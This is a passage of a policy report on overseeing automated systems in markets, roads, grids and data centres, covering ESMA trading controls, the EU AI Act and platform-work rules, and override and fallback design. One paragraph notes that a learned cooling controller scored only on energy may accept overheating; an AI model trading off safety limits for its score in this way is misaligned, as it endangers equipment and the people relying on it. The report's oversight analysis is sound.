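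A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve every order. Under the briefing, trading is algorithmic if software sets an order's price, timing or size, even if a person then submits the order. The EU's highest court took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA case. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the trade itself is not automated.

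ESMA requires pre-trade hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader. It wants traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as entering the order again. Firms must also check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. Each of Knight's child orders could have passed a size limit while their total grew far beyond what the customer wanted.

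A firm that buys or outsources its software remains fully responsible for following the rules. It must be able to suspend the software without the supplier's consent, and it should help set the limits. The person who monitors trading on behalf of the risk department must be independent of the trader. The head of the trader's desk doesn't qualify, and neither does the IT department, which ESMA believes lacks the power and tools to challenge a trader.

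Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance. ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change without anyone testing the result. For example, if a model's typical order grew by 2% a week, no single week's increase would look material, but after a year the typical order would be 2.8 times as large.

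This warning matters most for AI that firms retrain often. MiFID II and RTS 6 have no rules specific to AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, though the EU reviews that list every year. ESMA therefore applies the existing rules. It wants supervisors to check how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Some firms use AI to produce trading signals that conventional software turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA asks these firms to consider the risks of those signals when setting their limits.

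An advantage of this approach is that a cap on order size works even if nobody understands the model behind the order. The approach is weaker on retraining. The briefing, which is not binding, lists retraining among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider new tests, and a firm could consider them and decide not to run them.

### How well do the controls work?

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* explains that the trader typed the dollar value into the field for the number of units. According to Global Trading's *FCA fines Citi £27.8m for systems and controls failures*, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares,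 24 times what the trader intended. It was designed to spread its sales over time, which probably prevented a much larger loss.

The Citigroup trader had received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which at first displayed only 18 lines. Some of the messages concerned hard blocks, and others were warnings that a trader could override. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup £27.8 million (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024), and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

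The controls stopped more than half of the order, but any sensible cap on the total would have stopped all of it, because the order was thousands of times too large. The FCA found some of Citigroup's primary controls absent or deficient, even though Citigroup is one of the world's largest banks and Knight's failure had happened a decade earlier.

Smaller cases continue. The Chicago Board of Trade fined Hertshten Group $95,000 for disruptive activity before the market opened, according to Sikder (2026) in *Looping Messages Trigger CBOT Fine for Proprietary Trading Firm Hertshten Group*. Another firm had paid $150,000 over oversized orders for Treasury futures. In the UK, *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls*, by Pithia, Deane and Young, reports that an FCA review found significant shortcomings in how firms that trade with their own money govern, test and deploy algorithms.

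Enforcement cases reveal only the errors that got past the controls, so they can't show how many the controls stopped. ESMA expects firms to record how often each control triggers. If supervisors collected those figures, they could see whether a limit was catching mistakes or was so loose that it never triggered.

The evidence for trading halts is encouraging but limited. The E-Mini stopped falling after a five-second pause, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading. But nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. An index fall of about 5%, like the E-Mini's, would not have triggered the 10% circuit breaker that regulators later introduced for shares.

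A halt also depends on the exchange being ready for one. During extreme price swings in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading for eight days and cancelled all nickel trades made on 8 March. The FCA later fined it £9.2 million because its controls were inadequate for severe market stress, according to Finextra's *FCA hits London Metal Exchange with £9.2 million fine*. An exchange's own computers may also fail. RegTech Analyst's *SEC fines NYSE $9m over major trading glitch* (2026) reports that the SEC fined the New York Stock Exchange $9 million over a trading glitch.

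### When many firms react alike

Knight and Citigroup each made an error that a better internal limit could have caught. In the flash crash, by contrast, much of the software worked as intended. High-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and other firms' systems paused when prices moved too far. These precautions protected each firm but removed buyers from the market.

Suppose ten firms are each willing to buy $10 million of a share, and each has programmed its system to stop if the price falls by 5% in a minute. If one firm stops because of a technical fault, the other nine will still buy $90 million worth. But if the price falls that fast, all ten stop and the next seller finds no buyer, even though every firm could have passed an inspection of its controls the day before.

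Varying the thresholds across firms would help. If the ten firms stopped at falls of 3%, 4% and so on up to 12%, a 5% fall would remove only three of them, leaving $70 million of offers. The price could keep falling and remove the others, but there would be more time for new buyers to arrive or for the exchange to halt trading. A regulator that told every firm to use the same "safe" threshold would make the market more fragile. ESMA at least avoids this by letting firms choose their own limits.

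A firm can't easily test for this problem. The stress tests in RTS 6 double the firm's own message and trading volumes, but they don't reproduce its competitors' reactions, and the firm doesn't know its competitors' settings. Regulators are better placed, because Article 17 lets them demand each firm's limits. They could look for thresholds that many firms share and simulate a sharp fall in prices. RAND's simulation of an electricity grid raised a similar concern about many companies adopting the same technology.

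Outside researchers could help, but they need data. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate the costs that high-frequency traders impose on other firms, but could not do so directly because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the records after they published their first results.

### What could work on roads and grids?

Roads and grids can't copy the trading halt. If an exchange closes for five minutes, investors still own their shares, although they may lose money by waiting. If a motorway closes, the drivers already on it still need somewhere to go, and stopping a grid's power supply for five seconds would cause the blackout that the halt was meant to prevent. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, but drivers can't recover the time they lose in a traffic jam.

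An exchange also has a central record of every order and the member that sent it, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash second by second. No navigation company or road agency has an equivalent record of traffic. Grid operators see much more than either does, and investigators could reconstruct most of the Iberian blackout in the same way.

Power plants that disconnected to protect themselves during that blackout made conditions worse for the remaining plants, much as dealers who withdrew from falling shares in the flash crash left fewer buyers. Because a grid can't be paused to give operators time to reconsider, grid authorities have to look in advance for disconnection thresholds that many plants share.

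Knight's failure has simpler lessons for any operator, who should delete old code, connect alarms to something that can stop the system, and have a second person check each installation. ESMA's rule on running totals would suit navigation apps too. An app does no harm by sending one driver down Hall Lane in Newtown, but it blocks the road if it sends 600. It could cap the number of drivers it sends down such a road in an hour, as a broker caps the total of its child orders. But separate caps would not limit the total from all the apps. To enforce a combined limit, a road authority would need to know how many drivers each app was sending there, and know it early enough to turn the next ones away.

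## What do general AI and platform-work laws require, and where do they stop?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, which include only some of the software that directs traffic or electricity. Its main rule on feedback loops is narrower still. The Act would not make a navigation company cap the number of drivers it sends down a country lane. The EU's law on platform work, which people get through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, goes further in one respect by requiring companies to evaluate how their automated decisions affect people. But only four of the 27 member states had put that law into effect by the deadline of 2 December 2026.

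### Infrastructure in the AI Act

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, employment and credit. One entry covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says these uses are listed because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

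The Act's preamble excludes conventional software, meaning programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not cover the relays that disconnected power plants during the Iberian blackout, however critical they were.

The Act divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the operator, which it calls the deployer.

| Duty | Developer | Operator |
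|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign staff with the training and authority to do so |
| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Monitoring after deployment | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant | Watch the system, and suspend it and tell the developer if it presents a risk |
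| Serious incidents | Report to the regulator, within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure | Inform the developer and then the regulator |

The threshold for an incident report is high. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or to "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A ten-hour blackout is arguably reversible, and a traffic jam certainly is. A developer would still have to report either one if it led to a death, but would not have to report a month of traffic jams that only delayed people.

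Infrastructure systems are also exempt from two duties that apply to other high-risk uses. Public bodies need not assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, and people affected by the systems' decisions have no right under the Act to an explanation. This is presumably because a traffic light or a grid controller seldom makes a decision about a particular person, though residents of a street that receives diverted cars might disagree.

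### The rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment must eliminate or reduce "the risk of possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. The Oakland simulation fits this description, since its crime-forecasting software kept learning from incidents that officers found because the software had sent them there.

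It describes few of the other loops that control systems create. On road A, republishing yesterday's travel time made traffic swing out of control when drivers were responsive enough. The operator used the same formula throughout, so nothing in the system was learning. A traffic-light controller with a fixed model can enter a similar cycle if drivers change their routes in response to it.

A developer might also freeze its model and release a retrained version every three months. The wording doesn't make clear whether that product "continues to learn", although its outputs still shape its later training data. Article 10 of the Act partly fills this gap, though it too is about bias. It requires developers to examine training data for harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

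The Act doesn't define bias. If bias means unfair treatment of a group, Article 15(4) doesn't cover a forecast that sends all drivers back and forth alike. If it means any systematic error, the article covers more, but it still wouldn't cover the economist's 50% forecast of a bank failure, which was right on average but uninformative.

Finally, the biased output has to affect later input. If a system diverts cars onto a street with no sensors, those cars never enter its data, so the rule doesn't cover the traffic noise residents hear. It also doesn't cover a patient who dies because of a fixed model's recommendation against treatment, if nobody uses the record to train or run the model again.

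Computer scientists usually define feedback loops more broadly. The definition in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, requires neither bias nor continued learning.

A regulator could try to reach the other loops through the opening of Article 15(4). It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Traffic that swings because drivers react to a forecast might qualify. But resilience concerns how well a system copes with its surroundings, so a routing system that causes congestion would still comply if it coped perfectly with that congestion.

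### The dates, and the systems that came earlier

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, including infrastructure. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date does not depend on the standards being ready, so companies should not plan on another delay.

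A high-risk system that was on the market before the date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers all units of the same type and model, including those sold later. For example, a company that first sells an AI controller for electricity substations in November 2027 can still sell identical controllers to private network companies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Developers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs haven't changed, so most cities' traffic lights will eventually come under the rules.

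The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid changing old designs. The transitional article does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining a system counts as one. If it doesn't, an exempt model could behave quite differently in 2032 from the version that first qualified.

The Omnibus also made monitoring more flexible. The Commission can no longer impose a standard monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template included data on the system's surroundings as well as its accuracy, it would address feedback more fully than Article 15(4) does, though its use would be voluntary.

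### Traffic lights in, forecasts out

Whether any of this applies to a given system depends on the term "safety component". The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret it through examples:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | An analytics platform that suggests how to improve traffic flow but triggers no change |
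| Roads and bridges | AI that spots heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | AI that predicts maintenance needs, as one safeguard among several |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability, load or shutdown | AI that warns the control room of a coming outage; forecasts of demand or grid imbalance |

Under the Commission's test, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevent physical harm to people or property. Software that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm.

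The Commission's most revealing example is software that forecasts grid imbalances, the gaps between the electricity that generators supply and what customers use. The software makes a forecast for, say, each 15-minute interval, and a member of staff supervises it. The Commission acknowledges that the forecasts "directly influence market players" and that an error could mislead them, which can affect the stability of the grid. It still places the system outside the high-risk class, citing a "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the Commission's help desk for the Act repeats the example.

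Suppose such software wrongly forecasts a shortage on a balanced grid. Ten companies see the forecast, and each adds 50 megawatts to profit from the high price it expects, creating a surplus of 500 megawatts. On the Commission's reasoning, the link between the forecast and the surplus is indirect because the ten companies made their own decisions.

To be high-risk, the system must also be used by a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the test a narrow gateway and points out that the same AI system falls outside the category when an undesignated organisation uses it. Two neighbouring cities could therefore run identical traffic lights under different rules. Designations can be confidential, so a developer may not know which of its customers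 are critical entities. The Commission responds that customers can demand compliance in their contracts without saying why.

A navigation app would probably fall outside on both counts, because its purpose is a quick trip and a member state would have to designate the company as critical. ERTICO, a partnership of transport companies and public bodies, reads the Omnibus similarly for connected vehicles and expects the new definition to separate route optimisation from safety-critical controls.

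### Is the line in the right place?

The best argument for the Commission's line is that a developer has to classify its system before selling it, when it knows what the system is for but not how traders or drivers will respond. Reserves, automatic frequency controls and control-room staff can also keep a bad imbalance forecast from causing a blackout. If every input to a decision counted as a safety component, a weather forecast would be one too. In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers worried that the old definition could extend the high-risk class beyond what the risks justified, and they explicitly excluded AI that serves only to optimise performance or assist users.

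But under the definition they adopted, a component counts either if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) takes this to mean that even an optimisation feature qualifies if a malfunction would endanger people. The Commission itself says that a malfunctioning imbalance forecast can affect the electricity supply, on which hospitals and traffic lights depend. The word "directly" comes from the Act's preamble, not from the definition, and the Commission wrote its draft two months before the Omnibus became law.

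The examples are also hard to reconcile. The Commission excludes traffic analytics partly because "traffic systems can function without it", yet it includes the bridge monitor while noting that bridges can be managed without it. AI that detects anomalies on the grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about stability, but not when staff check the anomalies. An operator could describe much of this software either way. The Commission includes a traffic-control system that gives some road users priority partly because it could cause gridlock and block ambulances, but misdirected drivers can also cause both.

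Human involvement is not supposed to affect whether a use is high-risk, but for infrastructure it does, because the systems excluded by the direct-link requirement are mostly those that leave the last step to a person. The effects of these systems are also the hardest to test in advance. Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback therefore doesn't apply to the forecasts most likely to create feedback.

The critical-entity condition has a similar gap. A government might reasonably designate none of 200 companies as critical if each controls only 10 megawatts of home batteries. But if they all use the same software, together they control 2,000 megawatts with it, as much as two large power stations.

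However, splitting a product into parts should not let a provider avoid the high-risk category. Under the draft, AI systems whose joint outputs influence a decision count as one system. If an analytics platform feeds its recommendations straight into traffic lights, the platform and the lights would therefore probably be classed together as high-risk.

Full high-risk duties may well be too heavy for a forecast that passes between many parties. A lighter duty to keep each forecast as issued and study how the market reacted would suit it better, but the Act has no such middle category for infrastructure. The Commission could at least explain how it interprets "failure or malfunctioning".

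The Commission could still revise its draft guidelines on high-risk classification in early December 2026, when no final version appeared to have come out. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's blog post, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission until the Court rules.

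US federal policy uses a different test. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is used in safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as electricity grids and traffic control. They have to test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight, or else stop using them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The test can cover AI that only gives advice, because it depends on how heavily a decision relies on the output, even if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest,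 has to comply, but a neighboring privately owned utility does not.

### Software that allocates work

The AI Act will cover some software that assigns work, because its annex includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. An app that favours couriers who rarely refuse an order would probably be covered, while one that picks the nearest courier might not be.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies to automated systems that monitor people working through a platform or make decisions about them, whether or not the software is AI. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how algorithmic management has spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to cleaning, care work and translation.

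According to the European Parliament's summary, platforms must explain these systems in writing and in plain language to workers, their representatives and, on request, the authorities. The explanation must include the main factors behind a decision and the weight given to each. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing a system or changing it substantially.

A human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review and should get an answer within two weeks. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) sums this up as a ban on firing by algorithm. It adds that platforms may not monitor private conversations, track off-duty workers or predict who will join a union.

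At least every two years, National Law Review reports, a platform must evaluate how automated decisions have affected working conditions and equal treatment, and share the results with workers' representatives. This is the requirement closest to an audit of effects. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, the staff responsible need competence, training and authority, including the right to override the software. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or ending its use.

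An Italian case shows what such an evaluation should look for. Deliveroo used to rank its riders in Italy by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at peak times. Riders with the best scores could book the next week's shifts first. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found the ranking discriminatory because riders lost points for missing a shift whatever the reason, including illness or a strike.

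The ranking also had a feedback loop. A rider who lost points had to book later, when others had taken many of the peak shifts, so she had fewer chances to earn the points back. Her low score would then look like an accurate measure of her commitment. An evaluator who checked only whether the software applied its scores correctly would find nothing wrong. To detect the loop, the evaluator would have to compare riders who had worked equally well but had been given different booking times.

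Platforms carry out these evaluations themselves and can wait two years between them, although their software can change every week. The evaluations cover workers, not customers or people on the streets where couriers ride.

The directive's safety rules cover how the software makes people work. A platform must assess whether its systems increase the risk of accidents or stress, and may not use them to put undue pressure on workers. Human Rights Watch cites a 2026 study from the Technical University of Dresden, which found that delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. But the safety rules protect only employees, and platforms treat most of their workers as self-employed. Whether the rules cover most platform workers therefore depends on another part of the directive, which presumes that people are employees if the platform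 directs and controls their work. The Commission has estimated that platforms wrongly classify about one in five workers as self-employed.

The directive generally doesn't help a courier in a dispute with a private platform until her country has passed the necessary law. In late November 2026, Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had done so and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Four countries (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) had passed the law by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements.

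The Commission can now take the remaining countries to court, which can be expensive. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, fears that the Czech government will use the platform-work directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour protections in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). She finds some of the other delays less alarming because countries such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain have had elections or will soon hold them.

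### China's delivery deadlines

Chinese regulators have targeted one feedback loop in food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid penalties for lateness. The platforms then used data from these fast trips to calculate delivery times, which made even shorter limits look achievable. A platform that checked its forecasts against actual delivery times would have found them accurate, because riders were taking risks to meet them.

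In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told food-delivery platforms not to base their performance targets on the "strictest algorithm". Platforms were to set moderate targets for the number of orders and the on-time rate, and to relax time limits where appropriate. National rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve how their software assigns orders and sets pay, hours and penalties. In November 2024 the internet regulator and other agencies began a campaign that again targeted shortened delivery times that lead to traffic violations and accidents.

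The Chinese approach regulates the system's objective, whereas the EU directive mostly regulates the procedure around it. A moderate delivery time limit weakens the feedback loop even if no rider complains or asks for an explanation. But the Chinese approach leaves riders dependent on officials to notice the next harmful target, because they are less able than European workers to organise independently and contest one.

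Companies did change their systems. In 2021 Meituan, the largest platform, disclosed that it calculates several estimates of the delivery time and gives the rider the longest. It later promised to stop fining riders for lateness by the end of 2025. These are Meituan's own accounts of its rules, and there is little independent evidence that riders have become safer. Longer time limits may not help much if riders use the extra minutes to carry more orders. If a platform extended its limits in some cities before others and released its accident records, researchers could compare the two groups of cities to see whether longer limits reduce accidents.

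## Can the system be stopped or corrected in time?

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to let staff override and stop them. How much this helps depends on how fast the harm develops. A fault on the grid can damage equipment before anyone looks at a screen, while a delivery deadline that is too short may injure riders for years. Different controls suit different speeds:

| Time available | Who or what acts | What this can achieve | What it can't do |
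|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Automatic limits | Block a dangerous command or start the fallback | Stop harm from commands within the limits |
| Minutes | Control-room staff | Override an output or switch to the fallback | Stop faults that spread faster than staff can diagnose them |
| Weeks | Engineers and their managers | Restore an earlier version or retrain the model | Reverse the habits people have formed meanwhile |
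| Years | Senior managers, regulators, lawmakers | Change the objective or withdraw the system | Prevent the harm that revealed the problem |

### Milliseconds: limits set in advance

When a fault develops in milliseconds, people have to decide beforehand how the equipment will respond, as they do with remedial action schemes on the power grid. The operator sets limits, and a separate, simpler controller checks every command against them before the equipment carries it out.

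Suppose a model sets the temperature of the water that cools a data centre. The water is at 10°C. The limits allow at most 15°C, and a change of at most 0.5°C every five minutes. A sensor fails, and the model's next command is 18°C. The controller can reject the command and keep the water at 10°C, or trim the command to 10.5°C. Even if it trims every later command too, the water will never exceed 15°C and will take 50 minutes to reach it, so staff have that long to notice the fault.

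A limit on how fast a controller can change conditions can also block a correction that the equipment needs. According to a press release from Phaidra (2026), which develops AI for cooling, the processors in AI data centres can jump from idle to full power within seconds. If the controller could cool the water by only half a degree every five minutes, the processors might overheat, so the limit should allow fast cooling but only slow warming. Traffic control has no safe direction, because sending cars away from one road sends them to another.

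The limits need to be separate from the model because a model that only loses points for overheating may accept some overheating to save energy. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several controllers on a test system with 22 servers. Two learned controllers saved energy but were poor at keeping the air below its 22°C limit. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that corrected the model's commands after the model chose them. This correction, combined with initial training that imitated another controller, reduced overheating far more than adjusting the score did.

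A simple controller is also easy to test, because an engineer can send it a forbidden command and see what happens. But it protects only the quantities that somebody thought to limit.

### Passing control to the fallback

Google's data centres provide an early example of limits and a fallback working together. In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to staff. The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that it took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted one to the data centre. They list eight safeguards:

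| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions that the model is not confident about |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against limits in the cloud and again in the data centre |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
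| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the cooling equipment in contact |
| Rules as backup | Provides conventional control when the AI is off |
| Human override | Lets staff overrule the AI at any time |

Smooth transfer matters because the fallback may use very different settings. If the AI has been running the fans at 40% and the conventional rules set them to 70%, an immediate switch would jolt the equipment. A smooth transfer starts at 40% and raises the speed in steps. The fallback also needs current sensor readings before it takes over, or its first commands will be based on outdated conditions.

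Gamble and Gao report that the energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures. They also say that Google had kept the limits narrow, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. Widening the limits should get as careful a review as a new model, because it permits commands that the equipment would previously have rejected.

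Sometimes an automated control system can find no action that passes its safety checks. DeepMind and Google planned for this when they tested a learning system for cooling commercial buildings with Trane, a company that manages building equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the software only set targets for the existing controllers to follow, and returned control to the building's usual procedure if it could find no safe action. This arrangement keeps the conventional controllers in daily use, so staff are likely to notice if one breaks.

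### Practice in 2025 and 2026

AI now controls some industrial equipment directly. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents were controlling the removal of acidic gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's production control system so that the existing safety functions still applied. Early results showed that the agents reduced the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, by 10–15% and the use of electricity by about 5%.

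Those results come from the supplier, and the detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't give the number of times the safety functions had to intervene, a figure that would help an overseer judge how much the plant depends on them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes production-scale use of this kind of learned control in data centres as still in its early stages. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave nevertheless said in March 2026 that they were extending such control across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres.

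The most relevant official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies. It advises owners of critical infrastructure to

- make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which it does so;
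- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures;
- limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.

The Fadhili agents control the process autonomously, so they fit the last recommendation poorly. The guidance is voluntary and lets owners choose the thresholds. It is firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment.

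### Minutes: staff in the control room

Staff can respond to a fault that the limits missed only if they have time. If they need two minutes to notice an alarm, five to work out what is wrong and three to switch to the fallback, they can't prevent damage that occurs within ten minutes. An operator should time these steps in a drill and provide an automatic limit for every dangerous fault that develops faster than staff can respond.

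False alarms make staff slower to respond. If an alarm sounds by mistake every day and correctly once a year, more than 99% of its warnings are false, and staff will reasonably stop hurrying. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real faults.

Staff may also accept a wrong output because they trust the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A control screen that lets operators accept a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation for an override could similarly discourage corrections.

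Some groups are less likely than others to follow wrong advice from an AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public on identification tasks in which an AI system gave advice. When the advice was wrong on an easy task, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61% lower, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. For example, if 40% of the public followed wrong advice, about 21% of the West Point group would.

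It is less clear how far such results apply to professionals at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that found bias, the evidence was much weaker in studies that also tested experts this way, and several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. This is reassuring about experts who review one case at a time. Control-room staff have a different job, because they may watch a reliable system for months before it makes a serious mistake. An experiment has to include enough mistakes to measure.

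Staff who rarely intervene also get little practice. Yokogawa lists a significant decrease in manual intervention among the benefits at Fadhili. Suppose new software reduces manual control to four occasions a year at a plant with 20 control-room staff. If one person handles each occasion, each person takes over once every five years on average. CISA warns that staff may lose the skills they need when the AI fails, but gives no figures for how much or how quickly. The warning is plausible, and an operator could test it by timing staff on the same manual exercise every six months.

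### Do training and better displays help?

Supporters of human oversight reply that operators can prepare staff better. CISA recommends teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and writing clear procedures for taking over.

Some experimental evidence supports better displays. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 volunteers, including many chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group saw all the alarms, while another had the less important ones filtered out. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The group with filtered alarms was significantly better at keeping the reactor below its critical temperature alarm. In two simpler scenarios, the groups' error rates did not differ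 significantly.

This suggests that filtering alarms helps when there are too many to read, but the result needs repeating because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and chance alone would make one or two differences look significant. Showing the emergency procedures on a screen instead of on paper made no significant difference to how the hardest scenario ended.

The evidence for training is more indirect. The West Point group may have resisted wrong advice because of its training, but the academy also selects its students, and the study did not compare the same people before and after a course. Earlier research had also not settled whether inexperience, workload or interface design consistently contributes to automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias among pathologists.

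An operator can test whether training works for its staff by inserting wrong recommendations into drills and recording how many the staff catch. If training raised the share caught from 60% to 80%, it would be worth paying for, but staff would still miss one wrong recommendation in five. The operator would therefore still need automatic limits for any mistake that could cause serious damage.

### Weeks: staged rollout and rollback

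Some harm, such as a gradual rise in traffic on a side street, becomes visible only after weeks of data collection. The operator can then retrain the model or restore an earlier version. Either is easier if the new version is running in only part of the system.

Zhan and colleagues followed this approach in a commercial data centre in China in 2024. The operator first let their software control four of the cooling units in each of two server rooms, while conventional controllers ran the rest. When this worked, the operator let the software control six units in each room, and then all ten or eleven. The software also averaged each command with the previous four, so a sudden change in the model's output took effect over about 20 minutes. The cooling units became 14–21% more energy-efficient, without breaching a safety limit in more than 2,000 hours.

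*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid cooling, proposes introducing control software in stages. Engineers would develop the software and its limits in simulation, then test it with real control hardware. Next they would run it in "shadow mode", in which it calculates commands from live data but only records them. The software would take control only after these tests, and would do so gradually.

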